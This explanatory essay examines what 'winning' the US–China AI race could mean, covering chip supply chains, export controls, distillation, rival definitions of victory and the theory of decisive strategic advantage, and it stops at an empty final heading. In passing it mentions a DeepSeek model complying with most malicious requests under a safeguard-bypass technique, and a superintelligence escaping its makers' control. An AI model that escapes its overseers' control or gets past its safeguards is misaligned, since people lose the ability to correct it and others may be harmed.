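# What winning the US–China AI race would mean: an American monopoly on frontier AI or technology shared with allies

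## The contest and the terms needed to discuss it

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national power. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable AI models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI trail them and give many of their models away. American officials often say their country must win the AI race, but they disagree about what winning means. Some mean that nobody outside the United States can build the best systems, while others mean that most of the world runs on American technology, or that the United States and friendly countries stay ahead of China together.

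The two governments may not be running the same race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a US House committee, that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people at most mental work). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do talk about general intelligence. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable models bring a strategic advantage no rival can take away, while China is betting that wide adoption, cheap models and AI inside physical machines will count for more. An American monopoly on the best models would settle the contest only if the American bet is right.

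### Models, compute and weights

A *frontier system* is an AI model at or near the best capability that exists anywhere at a given date. A frontier system of early 2025 is an ordinary one by late 2026, so a country stays at the frontier only by building new models. *Lead time* is the number of months between one country reaching a capability and its rival reaching the same one. Chan put the American lead at "several months or more", while President Trump claimed "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in remarks reported in CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A *frontier monopoly* would exist if only one country's organisations could build or control frontier systems. This is a stronger condition than a lead, since a rival one year behind still reaches the same capability a year later. A *decisive strategic advantage* is stronger still. It is a lead so large that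 its holder could impose its will on every rival without effective resistance. Whether AI could ever produce one is disputed.

*Compute* is computing power, and for AI it comes mostly from specialised chips. The need for so much of it is a matter of arithmetic. A language model is, in essence, a very long list of numbers, its *weights*. Training starts with weights that are close to random. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model outputs a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It does this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb for the total work is

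operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. Take a made-up model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. Training it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One good AI chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need some 380 years for that; ten thousand such chips, wired together, would need about two weeks.

Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, roughly two operations per weight, but every request requires more of it, and a model that works on a task for hours produces a great many tokens. So compute limits both who can train a frontier system and how much work anyone can get out of it afterwards. In April 2026 Chan put the planned investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for that year at $650 billion; Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned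 a little over $53 billion across three years. Model design also matters. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token and so lower N in the formula above.

The weights are the valuable part of a model because anyone who has the file containing them and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or strip out its safety training. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it. Most leading American companies therefore keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download and run, and its maker cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies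 heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

Even when a model's weights are secret, other developers can gain some of its abilities at lower cost through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They need only ordinary access to the stronger model, which lets them send it a very large number of questions and use the answers as training material. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described such campaigns, and Anthropic attributes some to DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories. Chan thinks these campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation improves a model only up to a point and Chinese laboratories publish real innovations of their own.

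Governments also restrict technology through *export controls*, rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Some listed items can still be sold under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy this way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Chinese companies can also use *remote access*, which means using chips in another country's data centre over the network, without importing them. For example, a company in Beijing can rent time on chips in Southeast Asia and train a model on them. Washington moved against this kind of rental in November 2026.

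### Who makes what

People in the industry call the layers that AI services rest on (chips, data centres, models and applications) the *AI stack*. American companies are strong in every layer, but the chips in an American data centre have passed through many countries.

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips in the United States, and Google designs its own, but none of the three manufactures its most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan etches the circuits for the overwhelming majority of them. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC has begun production in Arizona but still does its most advanced work mainly in Taiwan.

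An AI processor has to fetch weights from memory continually and sits idle if they arrive too slowly, so AI chips use stacks of very fast memory placed right beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

TSMC in turn depends on machines it cannot build. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a laser strikes tin droplets to produce light of a very short wavelength and mirrors project the pattern onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Its mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and its subsidiary in San Diego develops the light source. Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and materials used around the lithography step. Tokyo Electron makes the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive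 chemicals, firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make the chemicals, and Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are two of the largest wafer makers. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have large shares of the equipment market for the other steps.

Even China is part of the chip supply chain, as a major source of the minerals gallium and germanium. Beijing banned their export to the United States but later suspended the ban. The suspension was due to end in late November 2026, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

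An "American" frontier system is American in its chip design, its model, most of its funding and usually its data centre. JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage in the competition, but also says that exposure in the supply chain constrains it. Not every supplier holds a veto. Taiwan and South Korea would badly hurt their own economies if they stopped selling to Nvidia, and American law reaches some foreign-made goods when American tools or software went into making them. During his first term, Trump cut Huawei, China's leading maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, off from Taiwan's TSMC, and his administration got the Dutch government to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from sending its EUV machines to China. Still, it seems that the United States could not replace these suppliers quickly, and that its controls on China work much better when the suppliers' governments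 cooperate.

China is trying to build the entire chain at home. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more of the market. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. These counts somewhat overstate China's position, because a single Chinese chip is well behind a current Nvidia one in speed and memory. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. China can probably supply that electricity more easily than most countries could, since it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

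Fabrication is the tighter limit. SMIC and Hua Hong, the main Chinese manufacturers, cannot buy EUV machines, so they use older lithography and expose the same layer several times to get fine patterns. Each extra pass adds cost and spoils more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects practical use to be years away. The model makers at the top of the Chinese stack are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), and Z.ai.

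### Five degrees of sharing

"Sharing AI with allies" can refer to different transactions, and someone who favours one may oppose another. The table classifies them by what the ally gets and what remains under American control.

| What the United States shares | What the ally holds | What American firms or officials keep |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Chips, and any model the ally can train on them | Control over future deliveries and support |
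| Access to a model | Answers from a model on American servers | The weights and the power to cut access |
| Hosting on the ally's soil | The same service from a local data centre, under local law | The weights, if security at the site holds |
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Control over later models, but not over that copy |
| Joint development | A part in paying for, building and governing a system, with rights in it | The American part |

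*Shared access* refers to the rows on access and hosting, where allies use the system but the United States or its firms keep the weights. *Joint development* refers only to the last row.

The rows cannot be ranked neatly from less trust to more. Selling chips transfers no model, yet a country with a hundred thousand chips and good engineers may end up more independent than one with a subscription to the best model. Hosting is the hardest to rank. The American company still formally holds the weights, but the host country controls the building, the power supply and the police. It can shut the site down, and its courts may claim authority over the data inside.

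The cases differ more in how easily access can be reversed. A company can end access in an afternoon, which reassures Washington but worries an ally whose hospitals or armed forces depend on it. Nobody can take back weights once they are shared, but a copy becomes outdated. An ally that receives one generation of a model but not the next has a frontier system for perhaps a few months, then an old model and the same dependence as before. Joint development would also give the ally a claim on the next model, if its rights extend that far.

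### Four possible winners

The word "we" in "we must win" is also ambiguous. It might mean American firms, the American government, the United States and its allies, or democracies in general.

The interests of American firms and the US government can easily diverge. When Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese buyer, Nvidia gains revenue and a Chinese laboratory gains compute. The industry's response, as JPMorganChase reports it, is that restrictions reduce the revenue firms need to stay at the frontier. If so, the country can win only if its firms do. Interests can also diverge at home. A company could hold the most powerful system in the world while the government is just one of its customers, or the government could take control of that system and leave the company's shareholders with little.

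A win shared with allies also differs from a win for the United States alone. Suppose American companies had a complete monopoly on frontier AI and sold access to Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea on terms that Washington could change at will. The American government would have won, but it is doubtful that those allies would have won anything, even though their factories had supplied the parts.

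"Allies" and "democracies" also cover different countries. India is a democracy but has no alliance with the United States, and the United Arab Emirates is an important partner for American AI companies but is not a democracy. "Democracies" can also imply a requirement for how a country uses AI at home, for instance that elected bodies can check whoever controls the strongest systems. An American victory that left a handful of executives or officials answerable to nobody would not meet that requirement.

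### Relations in late 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The May and September meetings produced a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Sky News Arabia reported in *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) that the truce dates from October 2025 and that the two leaders planned a fourth meeting for 14–15 December in Miami. Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September, within the existing trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).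 The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue and that the two sides set the next session for 27 November. The September summit also produced a plan for a channel between the governments for AI incidents, though an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action, but VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments still disagree over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

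## What governments, companies and scholars say winning would mean

American officials, companies and researchers define winning the AI race in at least six ways. How people define it is a fairly good guide to what they will ask for, such as tighter chip controls or help with exports. It is a weaker guide to what they believe, because most people who define victory in public are also defending a policy or selling a product. Some statements contain nothing to check, such as Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, took him to mean that the United States is narrowly ahead and has no reason to slow down.

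Much of the disagreement comes from three questions of fact, which Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. Is AI heading for superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at almost all mental work? Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly? Is China determined to beat the United States at the frontier? Someone who expects superintelligence, slow copying and a determined China has good reason to care about arriving first. Someone who expects gradual progress and quick copying will care more about who uses AI well. The questions allow eight combinations of answers, and a definition of winning that makes sense under one may be useless or dangerous under another.

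### Being first to a threshold

By the simplest definition, the winner is the first country to reach a set goal, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. In late 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2025 the Trump administration also invoked the Manhattan Project in the order behind its Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion article, recounts both.

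The reasoning depends on AI systems being able to do most of the work of building their successors. If they can, the first country to own such a system may keep extending its lead over all others and end up with a decisive strategic advantage. A country that built one even six months later would then gain little from it.

Nobody has agreed what level of AI would count as winning. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast from RAND, a research organisation that works on defence, the political scientist Karl Mueller says that he and his co-author use AGI for a broad range of systems and are not attached to one definition. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, argues that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one, because AI improves continuously.

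The more damaging problem is that if the first superintelligence really would let its owner dominate everyone, a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to stop the project by force. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued this in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. According to Common Dreams' summary, they say a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. A system able to overpower another superpower's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. People who believe the first superintelligence would bring dominance can answer that this would remain true even if a country refused to race. That is a fair reason to care who builds it first, but it doesn't show that anyone would do so safely.

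### Keeping a lead of one to two years

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quantifies winning in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*. The company argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in model capability by 2028. It expects transformative AI by then, which it describes as "a country of geniuses in a data center".

The paper divides the competition into four fronts:

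- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or which countries put AI to work best in business and government
- global distribution, or whose AI stack the world economy runs on
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable through the economic change.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first among the fronts of the race because it expects model capability to drive the others. But it acknowledges that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

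Anthropic's main reason for wanting a lead is political. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance and speed up research on chips and biotechnology, so that a lead in AI produces leads in other fields. Its last reason is that companies in a close race are tempted to skip safety precautions. Chinese laboratories already take fewer of them. When the US government's AI testing centre tried a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

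Anthropic presents two scenarios to illustrate the stakes. In the first, Washington tightens the controls, and Chinese laboratories do not match the American advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, and the lead attracts partners who strengthen it. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models trail by only a few months, Chinese industry and the Chinese military adopt them faster than their American counterparts adopt American models, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres, restrict distillation and promote exports of American AI.

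The paper refers to "democracies" throughout, but every leading laboratory in its good scenario is American. The allies make chips and machines, buy American AI and help to set rules. This is close to an American monopoly on frontier AI, with shared access but no joint development.

Anthropic offers no calculation to show why 12 months would be enough or six months too few. It also calls export controls "incredibly successful" while putting Chinese models only months behind, which it explains by pointing to smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation. This may well be right, since prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But the explanation treats a wide gap as evidence that controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they leak, so only closing the leaks would test it.

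A longer American lead makes AI safer only if companies use some of the extra months to go slower, which shortens the lead. In Anthropic's good scenario, however, the lead keeps growing. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His call is compatible with that scenario if the United States has time to spare, but hard to reconcile with it if every month of the lead matters.

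### Having most of the world run on American technology

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, defined winning by market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." He would count the same share for Chinese technology as a defeat. Kahl and Mitre quote him in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, rests on a similar idea. As quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, it opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Its roughly 90 measures aim to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supply, and export American AI to friendly countries. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, counted only two mentions of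 China in the plan and complained that neither dealt with Beijing's political goals. The think tank considers this a failure of strategy, but it makes sense if officials measure victory by how much America builds and sells.

Supporters of winning market share expect sales to fund the next generation of chips and models, and they expect developers who learn American tools to tend to keep using them. Some also want to spread American models because they think models carry their makers' values. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* distinguishes this approach from seeking a breakaway lead and from diplomacy. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, adds that American products will have to win on quantity and price as well as performance. The same reasoning explains why Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved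 Chinese buyers. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, the administration believed that "good enough" chips would earn revenue and spread American standards without endangering the American lead.

It is unclear what Sacks's 80 percent should measure. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, by Foreign Affairs' figures. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The United States is winning easily by those measures, but China is ahead in downloads from Hugging Face. It is also unclear which country Sacks's test would credit when a firm in Nairobi uses both countries' technology by running Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips.

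Market share may also bring less power than it seems to, because a customer who can quickly switch to a free Chinese model gives Washington revenue but little leverage. Sacks himself did not keep to one definition of winning. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that America is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", which is a reason to guard a lead and has little to do with market share.

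### Adopting AI fastest at home

Another view is that having the best model matters less than how a country uses AI. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece argues that economic advantage goes to the country that first spreads AI across its industries. It says China is probably ahead in this, noting that the country accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Kahl and Mitre also worry about factories, where they think American companies have fallen behind despite excelling in software.

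Winning also has a military meaning. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a lead of a few months means almost nothing in war, because armed forces take years to turn a new technology into a battlefield advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force.

Anthropic disagrees about the speed, and expects a government to field a new capability in weeks, "not years". Both claims could be true, but of different weapons. An intelligence agency can start using a model that finds software flaws the day it gets access, while a drone fleet needs factories, trained crews and commanders who trust it. If the capabilities that matter most are in software, a short lead is worth more than advocates of adoption think.

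If winning means adopting AI, both countries can win. American and Chinese hospitals can all become more productive without either country losing. Only military adoption is a contest between them. Rapid adoption at home can also do harm. Kahl and Mitre think that mass unemployment from AI could destabilise the United States, while Beijing sees automation as an answer to its ageing workforce. A government that pushed adoption as fast as possible might gain on Anthropic's second front and lose on its fourth.

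### Preventing Chinese dominance without seeking one's own

A more modest aim is to keep China from dominating the United States without trying to dominate China. The Pentagon took a similar position on China in general in its 2026 National Defense Strategy, which suggested that peace was possible on terms that favour Americans but that China can also accept. The National Institute for Public Policy dismisses this as a claim without substance.

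For AI, the nearest thing to a full version is *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Inspired by the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave later leaders as many options as possible. It is not a plan for winning the race, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. A country that can absorb an AI-assisted attack and still respond has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to panic.

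Others want restraint on both sides. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that holding back on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on which game the two states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer a deal. Kluth thinks AI looks more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who is certain that the other will not swerve should swerve, but each driver also gains by convincing the other that he will never swerve.

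It is hard to know when a purely preventive aim has been met. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so outsiders may be misjudging the gap in either direction. A cautious American government would therefore want a margin of safety. To Beijing, that margin would look much like an attempt to stay permanently ahead, and in practice the preventive aim could become the same as Anthropic's.

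### Competing without a finish line

The last view is that nobody will win outright. In Foreign Affairs, Kahl criticizes the Action Plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. He expects each country to lead in different areas, which he calls "asymmetric" AI bipolarity. American firms might keep the best services, while Chinese firms spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines.

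Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China. In the first four, the countries compete to innovate, to adopt AI in their national security agencies, to adopt it across their economies and to supply the world's technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they say both countries should try to avoid. They think the United States is narrowly ahead in the first race and much weaker in the next three. Their proposals include subsidised infrastructure for developing countries and limited cooperation with China, starting with sharing information about AI incidents.

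Anthropic also describes an ongoing contest for advantage with no finish line. Yet it says in its paper that 2026 could be a breakaway moment and that the window of opportunity is short. These claims are compatible only if an early lead compounds. Anthropic believes it does, because more compute allows more experiments, and better models then help build their successors.

The view that the race has no finish line is probably the most accurate of the six as a description of the present, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose a policy. With several races and no end date, an official can describe almost any policy as a gain in one race in exchange for a loss in another. The H200 decision, for example, may have helped American firms' sales and hurt their lead in capability, and a list of five races does not settle which matters more. Kahl and Mitre would also be badly wrong if a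 real threshold turned out to exist.

### What China says it wants

China's stated aims are more consistent than the American ones but vaguer about rivals. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, under which China was to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and reach a world-leading level by 2030.

American readers have summarised that last target in increasingly alarming terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) described the plan as a bid to "take the lead in AI by 2030". According to The Cipher Brief, US intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The Chinese text is less definite. It also says that China should become the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation,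 which can mean the "main" centre or merely a "major" one, because Chinese has no articles to show whether there can be only one.

The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. This fits Chan's view that Beijing wants AI in workplaces more than it wants AGI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with a plan for global governance. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, considers the plan's content familiar and sees the new institution itself as the point.

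Official documents are imperfect evidence here too, because a government that hoped to reach superintelligence first would have good reasons not to announce it. Two reports listed on the *Compete* page of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complicate the peaceful reading of China's aims. One examines thousands of purchasing requests for AI-enabled technologies that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The other finds that China backs "embodied" AI, the kind inside robots and drones, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a route to AGI. So China may not be choosing between putting AI in factories and pursuing AGI.

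### Who benefits from the idea of a race

Some critics think the race is largely an American story told by firms that gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing to 2017, when American technology and defence circles noticed China's plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the company's handling of personal data. He warned them that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Two months later he co-wrote the warning that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage.

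Critics of the AI race narrative say it has helped companies win military contracts and lighter regulation, misreads Chinese priorities and discourages cooperation on safety. Singh adds in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that outsiders cannot measure who is ahead, so the figures come from people who profit from them. She notes that Hegseth, in his January memorandum, assumes there is an AI arms race and gives orders on that basis.

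All this is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that the rivalry is invented. Transformer grants that some advocates sincerely believe what they say, and China did set targets for 2030, however Silicon Valley used them. *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands, 2025) argues that the country that sets the pace in an era's main technologies tends to set its rules. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether the companies repeating it have something to sell.

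The companies' interests also conflict, which the critique tends to miss. A chip company gains if winning means market share, because then it should sell to as many countries as possible, perhaps including China. A company that sells access to its own models gains if winning means a lead in capability, because then Washington should keep chips and model outputs away from the company's Chinese competitors. A defence contractor gains if winning means fast military adoption. Commercial interest may explain why so many American firms talk about a race, but it is no basis for judging which of their definitions is right.

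### From better AI to actual gains

Most of these definitions assume that leading in AI brings benefits. Andrew Lohn questions that assumption in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026. He says a country or company must first develop and deploy better AI, and that AI must provide a specific competitive advantage. The country or company then needs a theory of victory, which is an account of how the advantage leads to success despite everything the adversary does to prevent it. Winnings such as profit or military victory come only after that.

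First, better AI may not give a competitive advantage. AI has too many uses to assess one by one, so Lohn groups the possible advantages into eight types and illustrates them with cases from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. For each type, he asks when an AI edge would be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. For example, a much stronger chess engine wins nearly every game, but a superintelligence cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses because correct play always ends in a draw. A trading program can be counterproductive if it buys so fast that its own orders drive up the price.

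Lohn expects AI to give some decisive advantages, but not many, for three reasons. Other bottlenecks will remain, since an AI that designs a better missile still needs a factory to build it. Adversaries will take countermeasures. And one country's superiority may be too small or too brief to be decisive. The length of a lead matters for Anthropic's proposal because a lead of 12 to 24 months might outlast some countermeasures that a six-month lead would not.

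Even a decisive advantage may not lead to a win if its holder has no workable theory of victory. Lohn distinguishes six such theories. In *cooperation*, everyone gains, and partners may share both the supply chain and the rewards. In *dominance*, the stronger side imposes its will and the weaker side has little recourse. Lohn considers this the main American approach to AI so far, both among companies and in foreign policy. *Denial* means preventing adversaries from reaching their goals, and American export controls are the obvious example.

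Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, shows why the choice matters. The model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, it allowed the makers of the Firefox browser to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Better AI therefore gave a real advantage in finding flaws. The three theories define a win differently. Under cooperation, Firefox repairs the flaws for every user, including those in China. Under denial, the United States keeps the model from China long enough to repair its own systems. Under dominance, the United States leaves flaws open and uses them to enter Chinese networks. American spies can no longer exploit a flaw once Firefox fixes it, so nobody can fully pursue all three plans at once.

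In Lohn's account, a lead measured in months and a share of the market both come early in the chain. They might bring power or wealth, but someone still has to explain how they would do so.

### Turning the definitions into tests

The table shows what would have to be true to meet each definition of winning, and where its supporters have set no threshold or date.

| Definition | What to measure | Threshold | Date | Whose victory | Monopoly or sharing? |
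|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to AGI or superintelligence | When each country's best system passes an agreed test | Passing before China; no agreed test | None | Whoever controls the system | Monopoly, if the threshold is real |
| A set lead | Months until China matches an American capability | 12 to 24 | 2028 | "Democracies", though the laboratories are American | Monopoly on models, with allied help on chip controls |
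| The world on American technology | Share of world compute, model use or revenue | 80%, of an unstated total | None | Mainly American firms | Sharing of chips and access |
| Fastest adoption at home | Use of AI in firms and armed forces, and the resulting output | None from American supporters | None | The national economy or military | Mostly indifferent; allied robots and machine tools would help |
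| No Chinese dominance | Whether China could use AI to coerce the United States or its allies | It could not | Continuous | The United States and its allies | Sharing, because weak allies are easier to coerce |
| No finish line | Position in several fields at regular intervals | None | None | Differs by field | Mostly sharing, since no country leads everywhere |

Only the set lead and the 80% share come with numbers, and inside China they conflict. Anthropic's lead depends on keeping Chinese compute below some ceiling. An American share of 80% in the Chinese market would require Chinese developers to buy a great many American chips. Let H be the computing power of the chips China makes for itself, A that of the American chips it buys, and K the ceiling. Leaving other foreign suppliers aside, the two conditions are

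A / (A + H) ≥ 0.8, which means A ≥ 4H

A + H ≤ K

American firms can hold 80% of China's chip market without breaching the ceiling only if China's own chips supply no more than a fifth of what the ceiling allows. If Chinese chips supply half, American firms can have at most a 50% share. Chinese chips had nearly 41% of the home market in 2025, so American firms could not have had 80% that year.

Sacks was describing a global share, and American technology could in theory reach 80% without Chinese customers. Chinese firms hold only about a tenth of the world's compute, which leaves room for an 80% share by that measure. But China has about 17% of the world's population, so to reach 80% of all people, American technology would have to reach over 95% of those outside China.

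Supporters of sales reply that selling A now keeps H small later. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, defends the former policy of letting Chinese developers use advanced chips in offshore data centres, arguing that it took business away from China's own chip makers. Anthropic thinks the effect is weak, because Beijing was already investing heavily in chips years before the controls. It also warns that American chips inside China free Huawei's older ones for export. If so, the United States could lose market share in other countries as well as its lead.

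## Theory: when a lead in AI would become lasting power

Better AI is useful to any country that has it. The case for an American monopoly rests on a much stronger claim, that a lead of a year or two could turn into power no rival could challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the wish to race. AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is racing too. The assumption about decisive advantage bundles several claims together:

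1. AI systems greatly speed up AI research.
2. The leading country benefits from this before its rival does, so its lead widens.
3. The leader can turn better AI into military or economic power.
4. It does so before the rival catches up or finds a way to resist.
5. The leader stays in control of its own systems.

Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance and treated the claims as independent would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. The claims are probably linked, since AI that speeds up research would also speed up weapons design, so the right figure could be higher.

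The timing comes down to one condition. The lead time must be longer than the time needed to turn capability into power, and the rival must lack a cheap countermeasure. Let L be the lead time, T the time the leader needs to turn better AI into power, and R the time the rival needs to field a countermeasure. The leader needs

T < L and T < R

For the advantage to last, the leader must also be able to stop the rival from catching up. This requirement adds timing to Lohn's chain from better AI to a win, and the timing varies a lot between uses of AI.

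### AI that speeds up AI research

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI engineers already depend heavily on coding agents. They say this is arguably the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system helps build a better one, faster each time. But coding is only part of research. If it took 60% of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would run 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40%, spent on experiments and decisions, would take as long as before.

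Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement is easier or harder than the last. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to double its models' abilities, and each further doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, the fifth alone takes over 29 months, and progress keeps slowing.

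Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect diminishing returns, because a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this makes large leads difficult, but note that better algorithms might temporarily offset it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth. The review finds most of them unlikely to settle the question, but concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. Nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate, how much physical bottlenecks would matter or how quickly automation would spread.

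### What a lead of some months amounts to

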